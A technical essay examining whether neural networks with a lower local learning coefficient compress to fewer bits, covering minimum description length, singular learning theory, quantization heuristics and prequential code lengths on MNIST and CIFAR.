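# Do neural networks with a lower local learning coefficient compress better? Measured description length compared with LLC estimates

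## Description length, loss tolerance and the local learning coefficient

Training a neural network adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to fit a body of data. Large networks have millions or billions of weights. Engineers can usually store the weights less precisely, or remove some of them, without making the predictions noticeably worse. Researchers have long used the amount that can be discarded as a rough sign of how complicated the learned solution is. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks, measures complexity with the local learning coefficient (LLC). The LLC describes the shape of the loss around the trained weights, and coding theory connects it to the size of the compressed network.

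### Codes, and the price of sending a model

A code assigns a string of bits, called a codeword, to each possible message. Practical codes are nearly always prefix codes, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, so a receiver can tell where each codeword ends without separators. For example, a prefix code can send a as 0, b as 10 and c as 11. Kraft's inequality limits how many codewords can be short. If ℓ(x) is the length of the codeword for x, every prefix code satisfies Σ 2^(−ℓ(x)) ≤ 1. Conversely, every probability distribution p yields a prefix code with lengths −log₂ p(x), up to rounding. The lengths 1, 2 and 2 in the example correspond to probabilities of ½, ¼ and ¼.

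Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, illustrates this with a string of 10,000 binary digits, about a fifth of which are 1s. Under a model in which each digit is independently 1 with probability 1/5, each 1 takes log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits and each 0 takes 0.32 bits. The average is 0.72 bits per digit, so the string takes about 7,200 bits. If the data follow a distribution q, the code built from q has the shortest average length. On average, a code built from any other distribution p uses more bits per item, and the excess is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of p from q. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so it also defines a code for text. Its training loss, the average of −log p over tokens, is the average code length per token.

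That accounting assumes that the receiver already has the model. In a two-part code, which doesn't assume this, the sender first transmits a hypothesis H, using L(H) bits, and then the data D encoded with the help of H, using L(D|H) bits. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, is to choose the H that minimizes L(H) + L(D|H). The redundancy is the number of bits the whole message uses beyond what someone who knew q would need.

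The second term has a natural definition, −log₂ p(D|H). The first is harder to define because parameters are real numbers, and the sender has to round them to describe them in finitely many bits. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that for a neural network the choice of precision affects the trade-off between the two terms. In ordinary statistical models the right precision is known. Grünwald works it out for Markov chains, in which the last few symbols determine the probabilities of the next one. With n data points, the best-fitting value of each parameter comes from a count between 0 and n, so sending it exactly takes log₂(n+1) bits. Rounding it to a grid with spacing of about 1/√n takes only ½ log₂ n bits. This lengthens the encoded data very little, since an error δ in a parameter adds something like nδ² bits, which stays bounded when δ is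 1/√n. For a million data points, rounding reduces the description of each parameter from 20 bits to 10.

The description length of a model depends on how many digits of each parameter detectably affect its loss on the data. A parameter that barely affects the loss needs few digits, and one that has no effect needs none.

A standing objection is that L(H) depends on the code. As Grünwald concedes, the same hypothesis may be long under one code and short under another. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his notebook page *The Minimum Description Length Principle (MDL)*, gives the choice of a coding scheme for models as one reason he is "not altogether convinced" by the principle. A trained network's measured description length is therefore its length under a stated code, and a better code might give a shorter one.

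### Loss tolerance

The excess loss at weights w is K(w) = L(w) − L(w*), where L is the loss and w* are the trained weights. The loss tolerance ε is the largest excess loss that a compression may cause. To measure how far a network can be compressed, *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) takes a compression scheme with an adjustable setting, increases the compression until the excess loss reaches ε, and records the setting. If the scheme rounds every weight to one of a fixed number of values, this setting is the critical quantization level n_q*, the smallest number of values that keeps the excess loss within ε. The result depends on the scheme and on ε. It also depends on the dataset, because a compression that preserves the loss on one kind of text may ruin abilities that matter only on another.

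Geometrically, compression replaces w* by some nearby point with a shorter description, and this is easier where there are many acceptable points. Draw a ball B around w* and let V(ε) be the volume of the points in it whose excess loss is at most ε. A point drawn uniformly from the ball lands in that region with probability V(ε)/Vol(B), and by the correspondence between probabilities and code lengths, singling out the region takes

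−log₂ ( V(ε) / Vol(B) ) bits.

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) starts from this formula, which has a forerunner in Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's 1997 work on flat minima. The number it gives has no intrinsic meaning because it changes with ε, but the rate at which that number grows as ε shrinks does.

### Regular and singular models

A statistical model is regular if different weights always give different predicted distributions and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. This matrix measures how quickly the predictions change as the weights move. Where the model reproduces the true distribution, the Fisher information matrix equals the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, so the loss of a regular model rises quadratically in every direction near its minimum. Linear regression is the usual example.

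All other models are singular, including neural networks, whose weights can often change without changing the function they compute. A linear network that multiplies its input by a and then by b computes the same function for (a, b) = (1, 6) as for (2, 3). If a hidden unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights have no effect on the network's output. Degeneracy is the general name for directions or regions along which the loss barely changes.

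In a regular model with d weights, the acceptable region extends a distance proportional to √ε in each of d directions, so V(ε) behaves like c·ε^(d/2). Watanabe found the form that also covers singular models:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1) as ε → 0.

Here c is a positive constant, λ a positive rational number and m a positive integer. Lau and colleagues apply this volume law to a ball around one local minimum w*, and define the LLC as the exponent λ and the local multiplicity as m. When m is 1, specifying the region takes λ log₂(1/ε) bits plus a constant, so halving the tolerance adds λ bits. When λ is small, many acceptable weights therefore remain even at a strict tolerance.

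The law requires the excess loss to be an analytic function, meaning one that a power series reproduces near every point. The popular ReLU unit, which outputs the larger of its input and zero, is not analytic. The theory also concerns a true local minimum of the loss over the whole data distribution, whereas training stops near a minimum of the loss on a finite sample. The LLC can still be useful for real networks, but because of these gaps, its relation to compression in those networks needs testing.

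### Three losses with two weights

An example with two weights shows how the exponent works. The neighbourhood is the square in which w₁ and w₂ both run from −1 to 1. Using a square instead of a ball changes only the constant c.

For K = w₁² + w₂², the acceptable region is a disc of radius √ε, with area πε. The exponent of ε is 1, which equals d/2, as it must for a regular model.

K = w₁² does not depend on w₂, so the region is a strip of width 2√ε running the full height of the square. Its area is 4√ε, so λ is ½.

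For K = w₁²w₂⁴ the loss is zero along both axes, and the region where K ≤ ε is a cross whose arms widen toward the center. A point is in the region when |w₁| ≤ √ε/w₂², so if |w₂| is below ε^(1/4), every w₁ in the square qualifies. Integrating over w₂ gives an area of 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The first term dominates for small ε, so λ is ¼.

| Excess loss | Acceptable area | λ | λ log₂(1/ε) at ε = 2⁻⁸ | Exact bits within the square |
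|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | πε | 1 | 8 | 8.35 |
| w₁² | 4ε^(1/2) | ½ | 4 | 4.00 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2) | ¼ | 2 | 1.19 |

The leading terms of 8, 4 and 2 bits rank the landscapes correctly but are not their exact description lengths. For w₁²w₂⁴, the constant and the smaller term together subtract 0.81 bits, a large share of the 2-bit leading term. Experiments on real networks use tolerances much larger than 2⁻⁸, where the constants are not guaranteed to be negligible.

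All three cases have multiplicity m = 1. For the loss w₁²w₂², the acceptable area is 4√ε(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)). Here λ is ½, the same as for w₁², but the leading term has one factor of ln(1/ε), so m = 2. The logarithm makes the region larger, so at ε = 2⁻⁸ specifying it takes 2.1 bits, compared with 4 for w₁².

For a loss that is a product of even powers of the weights, λ is the smallest value of 1/(power), and m is the number of weights that attain it. For w₁²w₂⁴ the candidates are ½ and ¼, so λ = ¼ and m = 1. A sum such as w₁² + w₂² first needs new coordinates. Substituting w₁ = u and w₂ = uv turns it into u²(1 + v²). The substitution also stretches areas by a factor of |u|, which raises the numerator of 1/(power) from 1 to 2 and gives λ = 2/2 = 1. Hironaka's theorem guarantees that suitable coordinates always exist, which implies that λ is rational, but they are hard to find for a large network.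 Exact values are known for a few families, such as networks with purely linear units. For other networks, researchers estimate the LLC by sampling weights near w*.

### Parameter count and curvature

The simplest alternative to λ is d/2, half the number of weights. It equals 1 for all three losses in the table, so it cannot distinguish them. It also works poorly for large networks, because pruning and distillation often produce much smaller networks with similar performance, as Lau and colleagues point out.

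Counting only the directions in which the Hessian is nonzero and halving that number gives the correct λ for w₁², where the count is one and λ is ½. The method fails for w₁²w₂⁴ at the origin, where every second derivative vanishes and the count is zero, even though the loss rises when both weights move away from zero. The tutorial *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* uses an example of this kind to argue that the effective dimension of a singular model is 2λ, which can be a fraction (RLCT, for real log canonical threshold, is the algebraic geometers' name for the learning coefficient). The logarithm of the Hessian's determinant, another common measure of flatness, works even less well, because a single flat direction sends it to minus infinity.

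Curvature affects the number of bits through the constant c. Changing w₁² + w₂² to 100w₁² + w₂² shrinks the region tenfold and adds 3.3 bits at every tolerance, but λ stays at 1. The extra bits become negligible beside λ log₂(1/ε) as ε goes to zero, but at ε = 2⁻⁸ that term is only 8 bits. Two solutions with equal LLCs may well differ in compressibility at any tolerance an engineer would use.

The Hessian also depends on how a network is parameterized. Multiplying the weights of one ReLU layer by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves the function unchanged but alters the curvature. The LLC is unchanged by any smooth, invertible change of variables, because such a change multiplies small volumes by a factor between two positive constants, which affects c but not the exponent. Lau and colleagues stress that the proof holds only in the limit and that V(ε) at a fixed ε is not invariant.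 The number of bits that a given rounding grid requires is not invariant either, which is one reason to expect an imperfect match between the LLC and measured compressibility. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes a way to estimate the volume at a chosen threshold directly, which includes the information in c that the exponent leaves out.

### One coefficient for each solution

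In a regular model every solution has λ = d/2, whatever the data, so, as Urdshals and colleagues observe, solutions differ only in lower-order terms such as curvature. In a singular model each minimum can have its own λ. For example, the loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero at both (0, ½) and (½, 0). Near the first point it is roughly w₁²/16 and λ is ½, while near the second it is roughly w₂⁴/4 and λ is ¼. The LLC can therefore distinguish two networks with the same architecture and loss, or two stages in the training of one network.

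The LLC is still relative to the architecture. Lau and colleagues construct a model with a single weight, f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), in which f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. Learning f₁ has λ = ½ and learning f₂ has λ = 1/16, so the lookup table is simpler *for this model*, however long a program is needed to write it down. They regard the example as contrived and conjecture that the weights of real networks behave more like source code than like a switch between ready-made functions. Two-part codes are also relative to the architecture when sender and receiver agree on it beforehand.

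Training software normally computes the loss with natural logarithms, in nats, while code lengths are usually in bits, and one nat is 1.44 bits. Throughout, losses, excess losses and tolerances are in nats (per token, for language models) and code lengths are in bits. The LLC is dimensionless, because changing the unit of ε multiplies the volume law by a constant, which c absorbs.

Urdshals and colleagues proved a theorem that relates λ to the redundancy of a two-part code for singular models, but the theorem is asymptotic and nobody uses its code to compress networks. The question is whether trained networks with a lower LLC compress to fewer bits at the same loss tolerance, and how much of that relation remains after accounting for confounds and errors in the LLC estimates.

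## What theory predicts about bits per weight

Rounding each weight of a regular model to the precision that n data points justify takes about (d/2) log₂ n bits for d weights. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, quote a sharper bound for Bayesian codes. On average, the excess over the code length under the true distribution is at most

(d/2) log(n/2π) + ½ log det I(w₀) + log(1/φ(w₀))

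nats, plus a term that vanishes as n grows. Here I(w₀) is the Fisher information matrix at the true weights w₀, and φ(w₀) is the density that the code's prior puts on them. Curvature enters through the determinant. The bound requires I(w₀) to be invertible, which generally excludes neural networks, so anyone who argued from "simple network" to "short description" was relying on a theory that did not cover networks.

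### The theorem for singular models

In October 2025 Urdshals and colleagues published a version for two-part codes that does cover singular models. Suppose that the network can express the data-generating distribution q exactly, and that the n data points are independent draws from q. Then there is a two-part code with redundancy

R_n = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1),

where λ is the learning coefficient of q for that architecture, m is its multiplicity, and O(1) is a remainder that stays bounded as n grows. The same code works for every such q, so sender and receiver need to know neither q nor λ beforehand. The remainder stays bounded with high probability, not for every conceivable dataset. The proof establishes only this weaker form, and Troiani and Murfet restate the theorem that way.

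At a billion data points log₂ n is about 30, so a solution with λ = 100 takes roughly 3,000 bits however many weights the network has. A regular model with a million weights takes about 15 million bits. Raising the multiplicity m from 1 to 2 saves only 4.4 bits.

The theorem guarantees that a code of this length exists but does not rule out shorter ones. Yang and colleagues note that two-part codes are generally suboptimal among universal codes, which do nearly as well as the best member of a model class on any data. Here the loss is small and bounded, because the Bayesian evidence, the average probability that the model gives the data under a prior on the weights, has the same λ log n term.

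### How the code works

Sender and receiver share the architecture and a tolerance ε. They also share a finite list of distributions, chosen so that every distribution the network can express lies within KL divergence ε of some entry. The codeword for an entry p* has length

log ( Vol(W) / V(p*) ),

where Vol(W) is the volume of the whole weight space and V(p*) is the volume of the weight settings whose distributions lie within ε of p*. A distribution that many settings reproduce gets a short codeword, and one that requires finely tuned weights gets a long one. In other words, the architecture supplies the prior.

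Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the regions around different entries overlap, so the volume fractions can add up to more than 1, in which case Kraft's inequality rules out codewords of the proposed lengths. They say that careful spacing of the entries makes the discrepancy small. A packing argument supports them: if no weight setting lies in more than N regions, lengthening every codeword by log₂ N bits restores the inequality. With well-spaced entries, N does not depend on ε, so the added length is constant.

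To send a dataset, the sender finds the distribution in the model that best fits the data, looks up the nearest entry on the list, transmits that entry's codeword, and encodes the data with that entry. The redundancy is the length of the codeword plus the bits lost because the entry is not q. A stricter tolerance lengthens the codeword but reduces the bits lost.

The best compromise is a tolerance proportional to 1/n. Even the best-fitting distribution differs from q by a KL divergence of order 1/n, because it comes from only n data points. Making the list finer than that lengthens the codeword and barely shortens the encoded data. Making it coarser by a factor g lengthens the encoded data in proportion to g, while the codeword shrinks only by a multiple of log g. Leaving out constants, the total is λ ln(1/ε) + nε nats, which is smallest at ε = λ/n. In an invented example with λ = 1 and a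 million data points, the total is 21.4 bits at ε = 10⁻⁶, 31.0 bits with a list ten times coarser, and 23.4 bits with one ten times finer.

The volume V(p*) is hard to find because the chosen entry p* depends on the data. Urdshals and colleagues assume that every distribution in the model gives every outcome at least some fixed minimum probability. The KL divergence then lies between two fixed multiples of the squared distance between distributions, so it behaves almost like a distance. The region around p* therefore contains one region around q and lies inside a somewhat larger one, with tolerances that differ only by a constant factor. Multiplying the tolerance by a constant C multiplies the volume by about C^λ, which changes −log V by a fixed number of bits. Setting ε proportional to 1/n in the volume law from singular learning theory then gives −log V = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, up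 to a bounded term.

The list in this construction depends on n, which is a drawback. Troiani and Murfet remove this dependence with a single program that is not given the length of the dataset. The program halves the weight space along every axis, picks one of the resulting cells with probability proportional to its prior mass, and repeats the process inside that cell. Before writing the t-th data item, it halves often enough that the log probability of any item differs by at most 1/t² between the center of the cell and any other point in it. It then draws the item from the network at the center. The errors 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … sum to π²/6, so for a dataset of any length the log probability is within about 1.64 nats, or 2.4 bits, of the log of the Bayesian evidence.

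They use the program to bound the Solomonoff code, which gives a string a probability by summing over all the programs that print it, weighting each by 2^(−length). For data from a suitable model, this code needs at most nL_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n nats plus a bounded term, where L_n(w₀) is the average loss of the best weights on the n items. Because this is only an upper bound, a small λ guarantees a short description, but a large λ does not rule one out, since a shorter, unrelated program might print the same data.

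### Assumptions that fail for language models

The proof's hardest assumption to defend for text is realizability, which means that some setting of the weights reproduces q exactly. If the best network still differs from q by a KL divergence δ, the encoded data is longer by nδ, which exceeds any multiple of log n for large n. Troiani and Murfet's bound avoids this extra term by measuring from the loss of the best weights instead of from q. It instead needs a condition called relatively finite variance. For any weights w, the mean square of the log ratio between the probabilities that the best weights and w give an item must be at most a fixed constant times the excess loss at w. This condition forces all optimal weights to define the same distribution, which is easier to believe of a language model than realizability but still unverified.

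The independence assumption also fails for individual tokens, which Urdshals and colleagues call "a severe theoretical weakness" in linguistic domains. They instead treat each block of text that fills the model's context window as one data point, since training procedures often feed in blocks as if they were independent. In that case, n is the number of blocks, not tokens. This approach doesn't cover what a model learns in fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and they leave open whether the leading terms still hold there.

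With blocks as data points, there are still finitely many outcomes, as the theorem requires. A language model with bounded weights gives every token a positive probability, so the minimum probability of a block is also positive. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 and a window of 2,048 tokens, there are about 10^9623 possible blocks, so that minimum is at most about 10^-9623. The constants in the proof grow like the reciprocal of the minimum, so the proof's inequalities become informative only when n is larger than 10^9623. Language models may well satisfy the formula at ordinary n, but this proof doesn't show that they do.

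### From the best solution to the trained one

The λ in the theorem is the global learning coefficient, which belongs to the whole model and the distribution q. Furman and Lau (2024) explain in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* that the global coefficient is the smallest LLC among all the global minima of the loss. Training ends near one minimum, whose LLC may be larger. In their experiments on deep linear networks, they compared estimates at a randomly chosen global minimum with the known global coefficient. They expected the two to be close but were not certain.

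In an appendix, Urdshals and colleagues extend the idea to separate minima. The leading terms of the code length for the solution w_j are nL(w_j) + λ_j log n, where L(w_j) is its loss and λ_j its LLC. At small n, a simple solution with a higher loss can give the shorter message. As n grows, a complex solution with a lower loss becomes the better choice, because it is specified once but shortens the code for every data item. If one solution has a loss 0.001 nats higher than another and an LLC smaller by 50, these terms give it the shorter code until n reaches about 670,000. This reasoning applies to optimal codes and Bayesian learning. Urdshals and colleagues note that ordinary gradient training has been observed to make the same trade-off between complexity and loss, but that there is no comparable theory for it.

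### From volume to bits per weight

None of this yet tells an engineer how coarsely to round. To connect the two, Urdshals and colleagues give what they call "a less formal argument". Picture the grid on which a computer stores the d weights, with spacing h in every direction. Each grid cell has volume proportional to h^d. Rounding certainly keeps the excess loss within ε if the whole cell around the trained weights w* lies inside the region of acceptable weights, whose volume is V(ε). As a surrogate for this containment they require only that the cell have no more volume than the region:

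h^d ≤ ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where λ and m now belong to the trained solution. The number of levels per weight is proportional to 1/h. Taking logarithms gives the number of bits per weight at the critical quantization level:

log₂ n_q* ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε).

At a fixed tolerance, the bits per weight should grow linearly with the LLC.

A cell that fits inside the region has at most the region's volume, but a cell that meets this volume condition may still not fit. For example, a square can have less area than a long thin strip and still stick out on both sides. Rounding also doesn't require the whole cell to fit, because only the rounded point has to lie in the region. The formula therefore gives neither a guaranteed upper nor lower limit on a measured n_q*.

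The formula's absolute values are also far too low. At the tolerance of 0.5 nats that Urdshals and colleagues use for their main plots, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so the formula gives λ/d bits per weight. They report estimated LLCs in the hundreds for networks with millions to billions of weights. An LLC of 300 in a network with a billion weights would mean 0.0000003 bits per weight, or 300 bits for the whole network. They regard such small estimates as unrealistic, and errors in estimating the LLC may account for part of the mismatch. These errors can't account for all of it, because λ never exceeds d/2, so the formula gives at most half a bit per weight at this tolerance, while a grid with only two levels per weight uses one bit.

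Most of the shortfall comes from the constant factor c in the volume law, which the formula omits. The effect of c is negligible for a fixed network as ε goes to zero, but log c can grow in proportion to d, so dividing by d still leaves several bits per weight at any tolerance people use.

### A weight that does not matter

The examples from here on, unless credited to someone, are original arithmetic on invented losses and not published results.

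In the earlier example, with excess loss w₁² and two weights between −1 and 1, specifying the acceptable strip at ε = 2⁻⁸ takes 4 bits, so the formula gives 2 bits, or four levels, per weight. Four levels across a range of 2 have a spacing of ½, so rounding can move w₁ by as much as ¼ and raise the loss by 1/16, sixteen times the tolerance. Keeping the rise within 2⁻⁸ wherever the best value of w₁ lies between grid points requires a spacing of 1/8, which takes 16 levels, or 4 bits. A uniform grid has the same spacing for both weights, so it takes 8 bits in total, including 4 for w₂, which has no effect on the loss.

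The next table makes the comparison for the three two-weight losses introduced earlier, keeping only the leading term as ε goes to zero.

| Excess loss | λ | Total bits, volume code | Total bits, uniform grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | log₂(1/ε) | log₂(1/ε) |
| w₁² | ½ | ½ log₂(1/ε) | log₂(1/ε) |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | ¼ | ¼ log₂(1/ε) | ⅓ log₂(1/ε) |

In the last row, rounding both weights by up to s raises the loss by at most s⁶, so s can be as large as ε^(1/6) and each weight takes ⅙ log₂(1/ε) bits. To leading order, the grid uses the same number of bits for the first two losses, although one has twice the LLC of the other.

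The pattern extends to any number of weights. If the loss is quadratic in r of them and independent of the other d − r, then λ = r/2 and the volume code needs (r/2) log₂(1/ε) bits to leading order. The uniform grid needs (d/2) log₂(1/ε) bits for any r ≥ 1. The formula has the right exponent when all the weights are equally degenerate. For instance, if the loss is the sum of the fourth powers of all d weights, then λ = d/4, and both the formula and the grid give ¼ log₂(1/ε) bits per weight. The exponent is wrong when some weights are free and others are sharply determined.

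Weights that don't affect the loss need no bits, provided we know which ones they are. But the flat directions of a real network may not line up with single weights. If the loss is (w₁ + w₂)², for example, changing either weight alone can change the loss, but we can change both while keeping their sum fixed until w₂ is zero, and then store only w₁. Simple rounding to the nearest grid point doesn't include this step.

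The typical degeneracy is known for networks with polynomial activations. *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) considers networks whose function determines the weights up to continuous symmetries and finitely many choices. At a typical function of such a network, λ is half the difference between the number of weights and the dimension of the symmetries, and m is 1. The degeneracy is uneven because the loss is flat along the symmetries and rises quadratically across them. λ falls below this value when the map from weights to functions loses rank. In the smallest case, the output is ba²x² for an input x and weights a and b, and λ is ½ when the target is any nonzero multiple of x². When the target is zero, the loss is proportional to a⁴b² and λ drops to ¼.

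### Rounding a quadratic loss

Rounding usually causes an average-sized error, not the worst possible one, and for a quadratic loss the average is easy to calculate. Near w* the excess loss for a change δ in the weights is ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian. Rounding to a grid of step D gives each weight an error between −D/2 and D/2. If the errors are independent and uniformly distributed, each has variance D²/12. The expected rise in the loss is then

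Tr(H) D² / 24,

where Tr(H), the trace, is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Setting the rise equal to ε gives D = √(24ε/Tr(H)). If the weights cover a range of length R, the critical number of levels is

n_q* = R √( Tr(H) / 24ε ).

Suppose r directions have the same curvature κ and the others are flat. Then the trace is rκ = 2λκ, so n_q* is R√(λκ/12ε), which grows as the square root of λ. This holds however the flat directions are oriented relative to the weights, because the trace doesn't depend on orientation.

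The following table gives the results for 1,000 weights between −1 and 1, with κ = 1 and ε = 0.01.

| Curved directions r | λ | Levels n_q* from rounding | Bits per weight from rounding | Bits per weight from (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 41 | 5.35 | 0.33 |
| 400 | 200 | 82 | 6.35 | 1.33 |
| 900 | 450 | 122 | 6.94 | 2.99 |

A ninefold increase in λ triples the number of levels, which adds 1.6 bits per weight. The same increase should multiply the bits per weight by nine according to the volume formula.

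In the first row, the uniform grid uses about 5,350 bits for the whole network. A code that specified only the acceptable region would use 514, including the constant c. That is 5.14 bits for each of the 100 curved directions, about 0.2 less than the grid uses per weight. Volume is therefore a good guide to rounding in the curved directions, as long as c is included. Nearly all of the tenfold difference comes from the 900 flat directions.

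Curvature affects n_q* as much as the LLC does, because the two enter only as the product λκ. Urdshals and colleagues emphasize that degeneracy, not curvature, is the leading contribution to compressibility, which is correct for the theoretical code as n goes to infinity. But for uniform rounding at a fixed tolerance, halving the LLC while doubling the curvature leaves the required number of levels unchanged.

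The same holds for a single function in Graziani's small network. With the target x², the weights a = 1, b = 1 and a = 2, b = ¼ both fit perfectly, and λ is ½ at each. For the loss (ba² − 1)², the trace of the Hessian is 10 at the first point and 34 at the second. Over the same range of weights, the second point needs 1.84 times as many levels, or 0.88 more bits per weight.

The rounding calculation assumes that the loss is still quadratic at a distance of one grid step, which is doubtful at a tolerance as large as 0.5 nats. It fails at points such as the origin of w₁²w₂⁴, where the Hessian is zero and the calculated step size is unbounded.

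### Which predictions are theorems

The λ log n redundancy is a theorem, but its assumptions are ones that language models violate or satisfy only formally. The λ in the theorem is that of the best solution in the model. Nobody could run the theorem's code on a large network, because the two parties would have to list the network's distributions and measure a volume for each. The volume law and Troiani and Murfet's upper bound on the Solomonoff code are also theorems.

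The formula for bits per weight is a heuristic, and so is any expectation that a measured n_q* will follow the LLC along a particular curve. Urdshals and colleagues plot n_q* against the estimated LLC for a family of language models and find long straight stretches, which they describe as expected from the formula. But the formula makes log₂ n_q* linear in λ, so n_q* should grow exponentially with λ, whereas the quadratic calculation makes it grow as the square root of λ when curvature and range stay fixed. Any smooth curve looks straight over a short range of λ. Over a longer range, a straight line would fit the quadratic calculation if κR² grew in proportion to λ during training. The examples support a weaker expectation that, among solutions with similar curvature and weight range, those with a higher LLC should need finer rounding. Urdshals and colleagues give no formula of this kind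 for their experiments with low-rank factorization, added noise and pruning.

Varying the tolerance would distinguish the two accounts of rounding more sharply than varying the LLC. Cutting the tolerance to a quarter of its value doubles n_q* under the quadratic calculation, which adds one bit per weight at every λ. Under the volume formula it adds 2λ/d bits per weight, which is far too little to detect when the LLC is in the hundreds and the network has millions of weights.

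## Description length measured by predicting the data in sequence

The code behind Urdshals and colleagues' theorem is impractical for a large network, but a researcher can compute the length of a different code by training the network several times. In this code, the sender transmits the data block by block and never transmits the weights. The statistician Philip Dawid proposed the underlying idea in 1984 and called it prequential, a blend of "predictive" and "sequential".

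### The code, step by step

Suppose the sender has a set of images with labels, and the receiver has the images but not the labels. They first agree on an architecture, an optimizer and its settings, a rule for when to stop training, and a random seed. The seed gives both sides the same initial weights and the same order of training batches, so the same data always produce the same trained network. The sender splits the labels into blocks, and then:

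1. The sender encodes the first block with equal probabilities for all classes. With ten classes this takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits per label.
2. Both parties train the network on the first block.
3. The sender encodes the second block with the probabilities p that this network gives to the correct labels, at −log₂ p bits each. The receiver runs the same network on the images and decodes the labels.
4. Both parties retrain on everything sent so far and continue with the next block.

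If there are K classes and the first s blocks contain t_s labels, the total length is

L_preq = t₁ log₂ K + Σ_s (loss in bits on block s + 1 of the network trained on the first t_s items).

Each loss in the sum is computed on labels the network has not yet been trained on, so memorizing earlier labels shortens the code only if it helps predict later ones. The sum has no separate term for the weights, but the receiver can rebuild the final network by training on the decoded dataset.

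The same method works for text, with tokens in place of labels. If a training run goes through its data only once, and the software records the loss on each batch before updating on it, the sum of those losses is already a prequential code length.

### Regret as an area

The prequential code length is the area under the curve of the loss on each new item, plotted against the number of items seen so far. If the final network had been available from the start, the code length would be the area under a horizontal line at that network's average loss on the same data. The area between the curve and the line is the prequential regret. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, interpret it as the information that the trained weights contain about the data. A network that learns its task from few examples has a small regret, however many weights it has.

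The learning coefficient λ appears in the prequential code length of an ideal Bayesian predictor, which averages the predictions of all possible weights, giving more influence to those that fit the items seen so far. The probabilities it gives to successive items multiply to the Bayesian evidence, so its code length is exactly the negative logarithm of the evidence. Under the assumptions of the previous section, this length exceeds the code length under the true distribution by λ ln n nats on average, plus smaller terms. Because λ ln i rises by about λ/i when the number of items goes from i to i + 1, the expected excess loss on the next item is about λ/i.

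For λ = 100 and a million items, the sum is 100 × 13.8, about 1,380 nats or 2,000 bits. Each doubling of the data adds λ ln 2 nats, or λ bits, so λ is the slope of the line when we plot the regret in bits against log₂ n.

The line's slope is more informative than its height. The λ/i law can't hold for the first few labels, because it would give an excess loss of 100 nats on the second item, while guessing among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3. If the images fully determine the labels and the predictor guesses until λ/i falls below 2.3, which happens after 43 items, the total is about 1,100 nats. That is a fifth less than λ ln n, but the slope is still 100.

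Retraining in blocks has the opposite effect and increases the regret. Under the λ/i law, a network trained on t items has an excess loss of λ/t on every item of the next block. If that block also contains t items, its total regret is λ nats, compared with λ ln 2 nats if the network were retrained after every item. Doubling the data between retrainings increases the regret by 44%. If each block adds only 15% more data, the increase is about 7%.

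### MNIST labels in 4,100 bits

Blier and Ollivier computed prequential code lengths for two standard image datasets. One of them, MNIST, has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and encoding their labels takes 199 kilobits if every digit is given equal probability. They retrained a network with eight convolutional layers from scratch on 8, 16, 32 and so on up to 32,768 images. The labels then took 4.10 kilobits in total, 0.021 times the length of the equal-probability code, and the network classified 99.5% of the test images correctly. A variational code, which describes the weights explicitly, took about six times as many bits.

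Classical theory would not have predicted such a short code. The (d/2) log₂ n redundancy of regular models also applies to prequential codes, and is about 7.9 million bits for a million weights and 60,000 images. Blier and Ollivier point out that deep networks usually satisfy none of the assumptions behind this formula.

If all 4,100 bits were λ log₂ n, then λ would be 4,100/15.87, or about 258. This estimate is inflated because the 4,100 bits include those still needed to encode the labels under the final network, which aren't regret. The doubling schedule also adds up to 44% to the regret, and gradient training on a few dozen images probably predicts much worse than the Bayesian ideal. However, guessing on the early labels keeps the total below λ log₂ n, which lowers the estimate. If the rule from the λ = 100 example held exactly, 4,100 bits would correspond to a λ of about 420, so 258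 is only a rough ceiling.

Better training lowers the measured description length. In *Sequential Learning of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022) train the network in a single continuous run instead of retraining it from scratch. After predicting each new batch, the network takes a gradient step on it and then several more on earlier data. To avoid holding all the earlier data in memory, they keep several pointers into the stored dataset. Each pointer moves forward in order and occasionally jumps back to the start, so that old items are replayed at roughly uniform rates. They also adjust the confidence of the predictions with a single scaling factor, which they tune on each new batch before training on it.

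This method gave the shortest codes on three of the four datasets compared, over a wide range of computing budgets. On the fourth, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), retraining from scratch did better when computing time was plentiful. On MNIST, the method's code took 2,100 nats, compared with 2,800 for Blier and Ollivier's network. The final network had a test loss of 0.02 nats per image, so encoding the 60,000 training labels with it would still take about 1,200 nats. If the remaining 900 nats are all λ ln n, λ is about 80.

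The next table repeats the calculation for the shortest codes that Bornschein and colleagues report. The last two columns are arithmetic on their figures.

| Dataset | Training images | Code length (nats) | Final test loss | Length above final test loss | Divided by ln n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 2,100 | 0.02 | 900 | 80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 22,100 | 0.24 | 10,100 | 930 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 87,000 | 1.10 | 32,000 | 3,000 |
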